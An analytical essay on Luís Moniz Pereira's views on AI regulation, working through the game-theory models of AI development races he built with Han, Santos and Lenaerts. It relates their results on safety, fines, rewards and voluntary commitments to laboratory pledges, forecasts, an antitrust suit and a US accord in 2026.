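# Luís Moniz Pereira's views on AI regulation and the race models behind them

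## The race model and why the distance to the milestone matters

Late in his career, the Portuguese computer scientist Luís Moniz Pereira has studied when governments should regulate the development of artificial intelligence (AI). His answer rests largely on mathematical models that he built with The Anh Han of Teesside University, Francisco C. Santos of the Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon and Tom Lenaerts of the Université Libre de Bruxelles. In these models, developers race for a large prize and may skip safety precautions to reach it sooner. The four researchers conclude that no single rule suits every such race.

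Pereira is an emeritus professor at the Universidade Nova de Lisboa. His curriculum vitae, *Luís Moniz Pereira*, lists logic programming, evolutionary game theory and machine ethics among his fields. The university's profile, *Luis Moniz Pereira*, describes him as one of the founders of logic programming, in which a program consists of logical statements from which the computer draws conclusions. In the public talk *From Machine Morals to the Machinery of Morality*, Pereira (2021) divided machine ethics into a cognitive realm and a "populational" one. The race papers belong to the populational realm. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, gave a grant for them.

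They use evolutionary game theory, which doesn't assume perfectly rational players as classical game theory does. Each player in a population has a fixed strategy but from time to time tends to copy players who earn more. Occasionally, a player tries another strategy at random. If this happens rarely, a new strategy nearly always enters a population in which everyone else plays the same way, and what matters is which new strategies take over. In a large population, you can compare strategies A and B by adding what each earns against A to what it earns against B. The one with the larger sum tends to spread, even if everyone would earn more by playing the other.

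### The rules of the race

In *To regulate or not* (2019), Han, Pereira and colleagues base their case for using a model on the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology's effects are hard to foresee early on and that the technology is hard to change by the time they are clear. Data on an AI race are scarce for the same reason. The 2020 journal version, *To Regulate or Not*, adds that developers may cut corners if they believe they are in a race, even if they are not.

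In the basic model, two developers race towards a milestone. The first to reach it gains supremacy in some field through AI and takes a prize B. At each step, a developer works either safely, at a cost c, or unsafely, at no extra cost and s times as fast. A developer who always works safely needs W steps on average to reach the milestone, while one who never does needs W/s. The developers' products also earn an income b per step, which the two divide in proportion to their speed. If they reach the milestone together, they split the prize.

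Developers who skip safety precautions run two risks. At each step, others may find them out, with probability p_fo, in which case they earn nothing from that step and a rival who has escaped detection takes all the income. They may also suffer a setback and lose everything they have gained. The probability of a setback is p_r for a developer who has always skipped precautions and half that for one who skips them half of the time.

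The population contains three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and conditionally safe. The conditional developer starts safely and then does whatever its rival did at the step before. (This is the "tit for tat" familiar from the repeated prisoner's dilemma.)

With b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and a detection chance of 0.1, two safe developers earn 1 each per step and two unsafe ones earn 1.98 each. When a safe developer meets an unsafe one, the safe one earns 0.84 and the unsafe one 2.16. Leaving aside the prize and the setback, a developer therefore earns more by skipping precautions whatever its rival does, and two unsafe developers each earn more than two safe ones. At this level of detection, the case for safety has to come from p_r.

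### Short races

A race is short when the prize per step, B/W, far exceeds the income per step, b, regardless of how many years the race takes. With B = 10,000 and b = 4, a race of 100 steps is short because the prize is worth 100 per step. If the race takes 1,000,000 steps, it is long, since the prize is worth only 0.01 per step and developers earn almost all their income from their products.

In a short race b, c and the chance of detection hardly matter, and two comparisons settle nearly everything. Two safe developers each get half the prize after W steps, or B/(2W) per step. Two unsafe developers also get half each, but in W/s steps, and they keep it with probability 1 − p_r. Safety is therefore better for the pair when

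B/(2W) > (1 − p_r) × sB/(2W), that is, when p_r > 1 − 1/s.

Whether safety spreads is a different matter. A safe developer earns B/(2W) against its own kind and next to nothing against an unsafe rival, who gets there first. The unsafe developer earns (1 − p_r)sB/W against a safe one and half of that against another unsafe one. By the test of the two sums, safety spreads when

B/(2W) > (1 − p_r) × 3sB/(2W), that is, when p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

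The conditional developer has the same threshold as the always-safe one because its single safe step at the start makes it lose the race to an unsafe rival.

For s = 1.5, the two boundaries lie at setback risks of 0.33 and 0.78. Above 0.78 is the compliance zone, where the danger is so great that developers rightly take precautions voluntarily. Below 0.33 is the innovation zone, where unsafe development both spreads and brings the higher average payoff. The dilemma zone lies between them. There, everyone would do better if everyone were safe, but imitation still leads the population to unsafe development. In the simulations of Han and colleagues, with a population of 100, safe and conditionally safe developers prevail at a setback risk of 0.9, and unsafe ones take over at 0.6.

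In a short race, then, Pereira and his co-authors see a need to restrain developers only in the dilemma zone. Developers in the compliance zone already avoid unsafe work, so rules against it would change nothing there. In the innovation zone, such rules would lower the average payoff, which is what Pereira and his co-authors mean by over-regulation.

How special a case the dilemma zone is depends on the number of competitors. The more there are, the likelier it is that at least one of them skips precautions and takes the prize from all the rest. The lower boundary stays where it was. The upper one becomes 1 − 1/(N × H × s), where N is the number of developers and H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. For five developers and s = 1.5 that is 0.94. The same formulas give the boundaries for other speeds:

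| Speed advantage s | Safety pays the group more above | Safety spreads above, two developers | Safety spreads above, five developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

According to the paper, regulation improves matters "only under specific conditions". With five developers and s = 1.5, those conditions hold for about three fifths of all possible values of the setback risk, and where cutting corners saves little time they hold for more than four fifths. Almost no compliance zone remains. The conclusion that regulation rarely helps would come from the two-developer case, but even there the dilemma zone covers 44 per cent of the range at s = 1.5.

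The innovation zone depends on the model's use of average payoff *per step*, which makes a prize worth 50% more if it arrives in two thirds of the time. That is reasonable if the winners can go straight on to another race, or if society gains a good deal from having the technology early. But if we count the total payoff of a single race instead, two unsafe developers share the same prize as two safe ones and also risk losing it, so unsafe work never gives the pair a higher payoff, however small the risk. The innovation zone then disappears, and the dilemma zone for two developers runs from 0 to about 0.67. Whether a regulator should leave low-risk races alone therefore depends on how much an earlier arrival is worth, which the model assumes from the start.

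### Long races

In a long race, the prize becomes negligible and only the income counts. Detection matters much more, but the speed advantage no longer affects the comparison between two safe developers and two unsafe ones, because rivals of equal speed split the market equally whether they are fast or slow.

With the earlier figures (b = 4, c = 1 and a detection chance of 0.1), two safe developers earn 1 each per step and two unsafe ones earn 1.98 × (1 − p_r) each, so unsafe work gives the group a higher payoff until the setback risk p_r reaches about 0.5. Conditional safety, however, spreads from about 0.25 upwards. Against an unsafe rival, the conditional developer loses only the first step and then matches the rival, earning 1.98, so the test of the two sums becomes 1 + 1.98 > (1 − p_r) × (1.98 + 1.98). Between 0.25 and 0.5, developers therefore end up safer than is good for their own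 average payoff. This reverses the dilemma of the short race, and the authors conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in this range.

The paper's most surprising claim is that unsafe work should sometimes be encouraged in a long race, but this claim is weaker than it looks. Unsafe work has an advantage in a long race only because it saves the cost of precautions, c, since two unsafe developers gain nothing on each other by being fast. In the example, precautions take half of a developer's share of the income, 1 out of 2. If they took a tenth of it, with c = 0.2, unsafe work would earn the group more only up to a setback risk of 0.09, and the range of risk in which the authors would encourage it would shrink to roughly 0.05 to 0.09.

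Han and colleagues' payoff table also leaves out the setback risk for a conditional developer facing an unsafe rival, although that developer works unsafely at every step except the first. Under the paper's rule that risk grows with the share of unsafe steps, the developer should carry nearly all of p_r. With that correction, conditional safety spreads only if 1 + 1.98 × (1 − p_r) exceeds 3.96 × (1 − p_r), which requires p_r to be above about 0.5. Conditional safety begins to benefit the group at the same point, so at this level of detection there is no longer a zone in which developers are too careful.

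The claim does hold where monitoring is stricter. If the chance of detection is 0.5, always-safe developers spread at any setback risk, because each time an unsafe rival is caught, the safe developers collect the entire income for that step. Unsafe work would still pay the group more up to a setback risk of 0.33. In such cases, the authors propose less monitoring. They also find that very strict monitoring removes the dilemma by making every developer act safely, but lowers the average payoff. That average covers only the developers and leaves out harm to anyone outside the race.

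### What the authors advise

A regulator does not need to know the date of the milestone, on the authors' account, only whether the race is short or long, and then which zone it is in. For short races they single out the speed of development as the thing to control. For long ones they single out monitoring, which in the compliance zone works best at a middling level. Outside the dilemma zones they advise against any rule that pushes developers away from what they would do anyway, though encouragement may help where developers are slow to notice what pays. (The choice between fines, rewards and commitments came in later papers.)

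At a setback risk of 0.4, the authors would give opposite advice for short and long races. With s = 1.5 and the payoffs above, this risk falls in the dilemma zone of a short race, where they would restrain unsafe work. In a long race, they would promote unsafe work, because the risk is between 0.25 and 0.5.

In February 2020 the European Commission published a White Paper on AI that proposed binding requirements for high-risk applications. The journal version of *To Regulate or Not* comments on this proposal, saying that regulation should consider the timeline as well as the risk. The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, still classifies systems by risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, places duties on the providers and users of high-risk systems, for example in hiring, and requires disclosure that some other systems are AI. General-purpose models have separate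 obligations, which are heavier for models that pose a "systemic risk". None of these categories depends on how close the developers are to a milestone. This omission seems less serious than the paper implies, because the long-race result changes once the conditional developer bears its share of the risk. The short-race result is better founded, and it supports requiring more safety over most of the range.

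Han and colleagues acknowledge that their model is greatly simplified. It assumes that all developers have equal resources and can go faster only by cutting corners. Real laboratories differ in chips, staff and money. A developer with a large enough lead in these could follow every precaution and still win, which would make safety easier to sustain than the formulas imply, but a developer that lagged behind might be more tempted to cut corners. The model also fixes the number of steps to the milestone, though Han and colleagues note that the discovery of unsafe work, or a loss of public trust, could put it further off. Finally, the model treats artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad competence of a human being, as the finish line of one race. Han and colleagues think AGI would more likely require solving several problems, each with its own time-scale. In that case,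 a developer might be in a short race and a long one at once.

### Which kind of race is frontier AI in?

When the paper came out, it could leave the time-scale open. Forecasts have since become much more definite and have changed quickly. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, a post for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, that their dates had become only slightly earlier. By 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected that AI able to replace a leading company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Not everyone agrees. Mowshowitz (2026), who collected reactions that month in *Quickly, There's No Time*, includes many sceptics and lists the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as expecting superintelligence by 2030.

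Whether a race is short in the paper's sense depends on the income and the prize as well as the date. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), and OpenAI had $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. If a step is a quarter of a year and these two are the developers, the income b is about $27 billion. There is no good figure for the prize. A very rough stand-in is the $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion valuation at which Anthropic hoped to go public, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). Spread over the five quarters to the end of 2027, that is $300 billion to $400 billion per step, or eleven to fifteen times the income, compared with 25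 times in the paper's example of a short race.

Frontier AI therefore looks like a short race if the forecast is anywhere near right, even if the milestone doesn't arrive in 2027 exactly. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run* (Ehsan, 2026) and *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026) put the two companies' combined sales at an annual pace of about $131 billion, or $33 billion a quarter. Even with income that high, the prize per quarter would fall to the same level only if the milestone were more than ten years away.

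The estimate could be off in either direction. A stock-market valuation already includes the income that investors expect from ordinary products, so it counts part of b twice. But it also allows for the chance that the company loses, which the prize B does not. In the model the winner takes everything, but it isn't clear that the first company to automate its research would do so if its rivals were a few months behind. The model also treats income as constant, whereas Anthropic's quarterly revenue had grown from $1.4 billion a year earlier, The Straits Times reported. If sales kept growing at that rate while the milestone receded, a short race could become a long one.

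For a short race, the formulas also depend on two more numbers: the speed developers gain by cutting corners and the risk of a setback from doing so. The authors varied both to explore the model but did not measure either. If there are five serious competitors and unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, restraint is warranted whenever the risk of a setback is between 0.33 and 0.94.

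## Fines, rewards and voluntary commitments in the model

If a short race falls in the dilemma zone, someone has to lower the payoff from unsafe work or raise the payoff from safe work. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, compared the two approaches in a model where developers punish or reward each other without government involvement. Punishers and rewarders both always work safely. A punisher slows down a rival that worked unsafely in the previous step, while a rewarder speeds up a rival that worked safely. Both give up some of their own speed to do this. In practice, punishing could mean reporting misconduct to the authorities or the press, or refusing to collaborate, and rewarding could mean sharing knowledge or staff.

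In a short race, product earnings matter little compared with the prize, so a fine would have to be large relative to the prize to change developers' behaviour. With a prize of 100 per step, a speed advantage of 1.5 and a setback risk of 0.6, unsafe developers would have to pay about 20 per step for safe development to spread, by the test of the two sums. That is ten times what each of two unsafe developers earns from its products. If a regulator caught only one unsafe step in ten, the fine would have to be about 200 for each one caught.

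### Punishing and rewarding a rival

Punishment can work even when a punisher can halt an unsafe rival only by halting itself too. Neither then reaches the milestone, so the unsafe developer gains nothing from meeting the punisher. The test of the two sums comes down to comparing what two punishers earn, B/(2W) each, with what two unsafe developers earn, (1 − p_r)sB/(2W) each. The same comparison decides whether safe or unsafe development is better for the group, so punishers have the advantage over unsafe developers throughout the dilemma zone. Han and colleagues point out that in the prisoner's dilemma and similar games, by contrast, punishment promotes cooperation only if it reduces the punisher's payoff far less than the punished player's.

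Unsafe work doesn't die out, however. When every developer works safely, those who never punish earn as much as those who do. The non-punishers can therefore replace the punishers by chance, and unsafe developers can then replace the non-punishers. The population keeps cycling through these stages and is safe only part of the time.

Punishment causes problems when it slows the rival much more than the punisher. If a punisher gives up 0.3 of its speed to take 1 off its rival's, the punisher moves at 0.7 and the unsafe rival at 0.5, so the punisher wins the race. Its two sums come to 1.2 times the prize per step, against at most 0.75 times for the unsafe developer, so punishers have the advantage even if the setback risk is zero. At a risk of 0.1, two safe developers earn 50 each per step, where two unsafe ones would have earned 67.5 each. The authors warn against this over-regulation.

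Rewards work differently. Two rewarders speed each other up, so each moves at 1 + gain − cost, where the gain is the speed it receives and the cost is the speed it gives up. Against an unsafe rival, a rewarder has nothing to reward and loses the race. Rewarders therefore have the advantage over unsafe developers when

p_r > 1 − (1 + gain − cost)/(3s).

With s = 1.5, a gain of 3 and a cost of 1.5, the boundary is 1 − 2.5/4.5, or 0.44. Without rewards, it is 0.78.

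These rewards are generous, since two developers who give them to each other move at 2.5 times the normal safe speed, compared with 1.5 times for a developer who cuts corners. To lower the boundary to the bottom of the dilemma zone, the speed the recipient gains would have to exceed the speed the giver loses by twice the normal safe speed, whatever the value of s. Rewarders would then work three times as fast as other safe developers. Competitors who lent each other staff would rarely speed each other up that much.

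Rewarders also remain rare, because always-safe developers accept rewards without giving any, and so outperform and replace them. Rewarders still help by displacing unsafe developers and opening the way for safe ones, but in the simulations punishment usually reduced unsafe work in the dilemma zone at least as much. Rewards did better only if they were costly and their effect was much larger than their cost. Their main advantage is that they did no harm in the innovation zone, where most developers remained unsafe.

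In a population with both punishers and rewarders, the punishers, who collect rewards without giving any, displaced the rewarders. The results then resembled those of punishment alone. A reward system would therefore not last if developers were left to themselves. Someone outside the race would have to fund it, and the model includes no such party.

The 2021 journal version of *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* draws advice from these results. If nobody knows the risk of a new technology, as the Collingridge dilemma suggests will often happen, rewards are the safer choice. If it is clear early on that the risk is high, strong sanctions may work better. The paper gives new aircraft, medical products and biotechnology as examples.

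If a regulator doesn't know the risk of a setback, requiring safe work everywhere can still be better than not regulating. Suppose that every setback risk from 0 to 1 is equally likely, with s = 1.5 and a prize of 100 per step. Two developers left alone would earn about 47 each per step on average. They would earn 50 each if a rule made them work safely whatever the risk, and 54 each if a regulator who knew the risk suppressed unsafe work only where it lowers the average payoff. Over-regulation therefore loses each developer about 4 per step compared with regulation that takes the risk into account, but this loss disappears if we count the total payoff of a single race instead of the payoff per step.

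### Commitments that a developer may refuse

Voluntary commitments are meant to get the 54 without anyone having to tell the regulator what the risk is. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, add a stage before the race at which two developers may agree to work safely. The agreement stands only if both join. A developer who joins and then works unsafely faces a sanction, while one who refuses may do as it likes. This gives five strategies:

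| Strategy | Joins? | Facing a rival who joined | Facing a rival who refused | Punishes cheats? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed safe | Yes | Safe | Unsafe | No |
| Committed punisher | Yes | Safe | Unsafe | Yes |
| Cheat | Yes | Unsafe | Unsafe | No |
| Open refuser | No | Unsafe | Unsafe | No |
| Uncommitted safe | No | Safe | Safe | No |

In one version of the model, the punishers slow down the cheats, again at some cost to their own speed. In another, none of the developers are punishers, and an outside institution such as the European Union or the United Nations slows down the cheats instead.

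Developers who openly refuse to make a safety commitment go unpunished because they have broken no promise. They may also be right to refuse, if the race is in the innovation zone. A regulator who punished all unsafe work would suppress theirs too, and could avoid this only by first finding out which zone the race was in.

To see how the option to refuse gets round this, consider a punisher who meets an open refuser. They have no agreement, so the punisher works unsafely as well, from the first step. They reach the milestone together and each earns (1 − p_r)sB/(2W), exactly what two refusers would earn. Two punishers, who do have an agreement, earn B/(2W) each. By the test of the two sums, punishers spread when

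B/(2W) + (1 − p_r)sB/(2W) > 2 × (1 − p_r)sB/(2W), that is, when p_r > 1 − 1/s.

This is the lower boundary of the dilemma zone, 0.33 for s = 1.5. Refusers do better than punishers below it and worse above it, so developers who copy success end up doing what is best for the group. Unlike the conditionally safe developer of the basic model, the punisher doesn't lose the first step, because it knows from the refusal what its rival will do.

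Without the sanction, cheats win the prize from committed developers, just as unsafe developers won it from safe ones, and the boundary returns to 0.78. If punishment slows the punisher and the cheat by as much as in the earlier example, the cheat moves at 0.5 and loses to the punisher, who moves at 0.7. In simulations where punishing slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some cheats survived. The authors suggest that damage to a cheat's public reputation might serve as a sanction.

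In the simulations, which again use s = 1.5 and a population of 100, open refusers prevailed in the innovation zone and committed punishers prevailed in the lower part of the dilemma zone. At higher risks, most developers worked safely without any commitment. At a setback risk of 0.6, unsafe work was rarer with commitments than with punishment alone for most combinations of the punisher's cost and the punishment's effect. At risks of 0.75 and 0.9, safe work prevailed either way. The institution had much the same effect when it slowed only developers who broke a promise, but one that punished all unsafe work again suppressed such work in the innovation zone.

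The regulator does not need to know the setback risk, but the developers have to discover it. In the model, they do so by copying whoever earns more, and setbacks reduce the earnings of unsafe developers. This is plausible for faulty products that customers return or accidents that happen every year. It is much less plausible for a rare disaster, because refusers would look successful until it happened, and others would copy them. The mechanism therefore works least well for the dangers of advanced AI that worry people most.

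The result also depends on some committed developers working unsafely when a rival refuses to commit. In an appendix to the preprint, Han and colleagues report similar levels of safety in every zone for a variant in which committed developers stay safe towards refusers. But the variant applies only to developers who do not punish, and punishers still work unsafely when they meet a refuser. If they stayed safe too, the refuser would win the whole prize, and refusers would do better than punishers up to a risk of 0.78.

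With two developers, a refusal to commit releases only one rival from its promise. With five, one refusal might release the other four, or the four might keep their agreement and lose to the developer that refused. Han and colleagues leave commitments among more than two developers to later work, which is a serious gap because frontier AI has more than two competitors.

Han and colleagues contrast their proposal with the Windfall Clause, O'Keefe and colleagues' 2020 proposal that companies promise in advance to share a large part of any extreme profits with society. They object that the clause would require substantial new legal machinery, whereas ordinary contracts could secure a promise to work safely. The difference may be smaller than they suggest, since they also expect that an international institution would have to enforce commitments in a global race. A better argument for their proposal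 is that, in the model, the Windfall Clause would do little to make the race safer. The boundaries of the zones in a short race do not depend on the size of the prize, provided that it far exceeds the income. A developer who had to give away half of a prize worth 100 per step would still be racing for 50, and would have just as much reason to cut corners.

### Steering a few well-connected developers

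In the models described so far, every developer is equally likely to meet every other. In *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings* (2022), Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, including Pereira and Han, place up to about a thousand developers on a network where each competes with and copies only its neighbours. They leave out punishment and commitments, so a developer is either always safe or always unsafe.

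Almost nothing changed on a regular grid, where every developer has the same number of neighbours. On networks where most developers have few connections and a few hubs have a great many, safe work survived in a short race at lower setback risks than before, and the dilemma zone shrank but did not disappear. The effect was stronger if a developer's neighbours also tended to be connected to each other.

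The authors then made some developers permanently safe "zealots", starting with the hubs, the best-connected developers. In a short race with a setback risk of 0.5, in the dilemma zone, turning the hubs into zealots sharply reduced unsafe work in the rest of the population. Converting less connected developers as well reduced it a little further, then hardly at all. At a risk of 0.1, in the innovation zone, unsafe work declined more gradually. A regulator who was unsure of the risk could therefore steer the hubs toward safety with only a modest loss if the risk turned out to be low. The approach did not work with too few zealots, and giving them extra money or speed did not make up for the shortage.

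In a long race, steering can make too many developers safe. One zealot in the largest hub, or 0.1 per cent of the population, was usually enough to make everyone safe. That helped at a setback risk of 0.3, with the stricter monitoring that Cimpeanu and colleagues assumed, but at a risk of 0.1 it suppressed work that counts as beneficial innovation in the model. They suggest that adding conditionally safe developers, whom they left out, might remove this drawback.

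A few participants can be enough, but only on a network where some developers have many more connections than others. These hubs are influential because they take part in many races and add up the winnings. When the authors divided each developer's payoff by its number of connections, most of the benefit disappeared. The result seems more useful for the wider industry, where some companies compete in dozens of markets and others in one, than for the few frontier laboratories. If five laboratories all compete with one another, none is better connected than the rest, and they form the same fully connected network the authors started with.

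### Pledges between real laboratories

In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic promised to stop developing and deploying its models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. In February 2026 the company replaced that promise with a set of public goals, which Anthropic (2026) said were not "hard commitments". The reason, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), is that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

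No other developer joined Anthropic in that promise, and there was no penalty for breaking it. In the model's terms, Anthropic was an uncommitted safe developer, which loses to unsafe rivals unless the risk of a setback is very high. So we would expect such a promise to fail under the basic race model. Its failure is weak evidence about the commitments that Han and colleagues studied, which bind two parties and allow a party that cheats to be punished.

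In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which also funded the race papers, published a review of AI companies' safety practices. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, which encourages further loosening. Unsafe work spreads by imitation in a similar way in the model.

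The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, has been less forgiving of Anthropic itself. In November it led a public statement that accused the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. More than 1,000 people signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #86*). Anthropic has a partial defence under the race model, because a developer that holds back alone in the dilemma zone only lets someone else win the prize. This defence doesn't hold for a company with a clear lead.

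Anthropic makes a new promise for that case. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will delay its own work as far as safety requires, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can show that it has catastrophic risks under control, Anthropic also promises to match their precautions, delaying if necessary. This second promise resembles the committed safe strategy, in which a developer acts safely with those who do the same and is free to race against the rest. However, no competitor has to agree to anything, and Anthropic itself judges whether the conditions hold. Its board can also change the policy, whereas a developer in the race model cannot withdraw from a commitment once the race has begun.

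Even a willing partner would find it hard to detect a breach. In the model, a punisher sees each unsafe step and responds at the next. But Anthropic often could not tell whether its own models had crossed one of its thresholds, and a rival would know even less. In biology, for example, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial did not settle whether it was high. Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed to stress-test each other's public models, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #82*. That would have given each company some of the information a punisher needs.

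Agreements between competitors also face a legal obstacle. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California, alleging an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing to slow down, but not to a company slowing down on its own (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

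If the plaintiffs are right about the law, companies may use the kind of restraint that fails in the model but not the kind that works. A court might treat a promise to take certain precautions differently from a promise to go slowly. In the model, though, precautions always reduce speed, so any agreement to be safe is also an agreement to slow down. A company that punished a rival by refusing to work with it, or by deliberately holding it back, might also face a complaint for that. Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the US government for a narrow waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the companies did not need to wait for one.

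Enforcement by a public institution would avoid much of this problem. The plaintiffs accept that companies may ask for regulation or for an exemption from antitrust law, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). President Trump had rejected the calls for regulation. On 29 September, however, he published an accord in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia made voluntary safety commitments, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks's *AISN #83* (2026). The accord gives each company the partners that Anthropic's old promise lacked. By the model's logic, it will restrain them only if a signatory loses more than it gains by cheating. It also covers only American companies. According to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*, Anthropic had argued in June that a real pause would need companies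 in several countries, above all the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify.

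## What Pereira has said about regulation in public

Pereira seldom mentions the race models in his own interviews and essays, and much of what he asks for is outside their scope. With Han and Lenaerts, he presented recommendations based on the models to general readers in an article for The Conversation, a website where academics explain their research. In March 2021, he announced it to the Portuguese Association for Artificial Intelligence as "our article" (Pereira, 2021, *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough*).

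The three write that there are hundreds of AI races, some between companies and others between countries. Some laboratories compete to make marketing software and others to combine AI with military hardware. In their simulations of quick races, or "AI sprints", developers who skipped precautions always won, so they argue that regulators should start with the races due to end soonest. "AI marathons" need regulation less urgently, because careful developers sometimes won them and regulation kept developers from achieving as much as they could. The three write that one rule for both would have results "far from ideal", so regulators should work out how long each race is likely to last.

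This popular version leaves out the risk of a setback. In the paper, unsafe developers do not always win, and even a short race needs regulation only in the dilemma zone. The article also measures a race's length by time alone, while the paper compares the prize with the income developers earn during the race. By the paper's definition, a race could last twenty years and still count as short if the developers had almost nothing to sell before it ended.

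Suppose that all setback risks are equally likely and that unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work. With five developers, a regulator who followed the simpler rule and restrained every sprint would raise the average payoff per step by 24 per cent compared with leaving them alone. A regulator who knew the risk, and stepped in only in the dilemma zone, would raise it by 34 per cent. The slogan is therefore a fair approximation to the paper for a crowded race, and a regulator who follows it does not have to measure a risk that nobody knows how to measure.

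The advice on marathons is sounder than the paper's call to encourage unsafe work in some of them. Once the conditionally safe developer's setback risk is corrected, a weakly monitored long race needs no rules to encourage either safe or unsafe work. With the paper's figures, a rule that made everyone work safely would cut developers' average payoff by about a fifth. If precautions took a tenth of a developer's share of the income instead of half, the cut would be less than 1 per cent, and the rule would stifle little.

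### Interviews and essays

Pereira called for more attention to ethics before the team had published any results. In the spring of 2018 he warned the weekly newspaper Expresso about malicious uses of AI, according to NOVA LINCS's *Artificial Intelligence without ethics?* (2018), a notice from his research centre. He wanted ethics included in the European programmes meant to make the continent's AI industry more competitive.

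He described the race project that November in an interview with the magazine Visão, published in Portuguese as *Entrevista de Luís Moniz Pereira à revista VISÃO* (Antunes, 2018) and in his own English version as *A machine is cheaper than a human for the same task* (Pereira, 2018). The Future of Life Institute had chosen the project as one of ten from 200 applications. He said the project aimed to find mechanisms that would lead companies to make safe software. Rewards and penalties could depend on how far each company cooperated with the rest. A company that neglected safety might stop receiving information from its competitors, or lose access to a common fund that everyone had paid into at the start.

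The team later used sharing information as one example of a reward. Unfortunately, the models of rewards and punishments don't include the common fund. If everyone had to pay into it before the race, nobody could accept rewards without giving any.

The fund would have to be very large, though. Losing a stake in it works like a fine, and the fine had to be about 20 per step in the earlier example of a short race. If the forfeited stake went to a safe rival, about 13 per step would be enough, provided that the fund's managers caught every unsafe developer. That is still nearly seven times what each of two unsafe developers earns from its products, so investors would have to put up most of the money.

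In Visão, Pereira complained that the law and the technology were both behind. He said no technique existed for certifying that a machine would behave morally, and he wanted safety software that met international standards and could withstand hackers. If two driverless cars collided, he said, nobody knew whether to blame the car, its maker, its owner or the state, and legal experts were waiting to see what happened. He proposed giving machines a base of general moral rules, which programmers would adapt to each culture and the machine could revise over time. He expected this to take several decades. He said nothing about leaving some races unregulated.

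Arlindo Oliveira, then president of the Instituto Superior Técnico, raised a difficulty for this plan a few months later in a 2019 Expresso interview with Azevedo, *É muito difícil introduzir regras morais na inteligência artificial*. He argued that there is no place to write such a rule in systems that learn from data. A program that learns whom to hire from a company's past decisions may learn to discriminate by race if the company did. Oliveira said that legislators can forbid this, and in Portugal already had, but that nobody knows whether employers obey. His objection applies less to the models of the AI race, which only require that someone can tell safe work from unsafe work, though that may be just as hard.

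Alongside the interview, Azevedo reported a joint warning from Pereira, Han and Lenaerts, who were presenting a paper at a conference in Honolulu that week. They said the public might come to reject AI altogether if developers racing for supremacy neglected ethics and safety, but they did not ask governments to do anything. The warning gives companies a self-interested reason to be careful, but not a strong one, because a public backlash would hurt careful developers as well as careless ones. Each company would bear only part of the damage it caused but keep all the advantage of its speed.

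In Visão, Pereira worried most about who would profit. He foresaw a society of castes, with the owners of robots and software at the top, then those who manage the machines, and the exploited at the bottom. He expected the owners to use robots to put down revolts. He asked why a company's president should be the main beneficiary of something that universities and the rest of society had contributed to. He called for "quite a much larger redistribution" of wealth, though he did not say by what tax or law.

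Safety rules would do nothing about this, because a developer who took every precaution could put just as many people out of work. The race models don't address it either, since the benefit to be protected in them is the developers' average payoff, which doesn't depend on who owns the companies. The two positions are still compatible, because a heavy tax on the prize, like the Windfall Clause, would not change how safe a short race is.

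By February 2023 he had turned to how the state could use its role as a buyer of AI. Pereira (2023), in *Inteligência Artificial Ética na Administração Pública*, points out that most writing on AI treats government as a regulator, although it also buys a lot of AI for health, education and other services. He wants public bodies to settle ethical questions before they buy, and to put clear ethical criteria in their tender documents. Companies wanting to sell to the state would then have to meet public standards, which he expects to spread through the private sector. He doesn't cite the race models.

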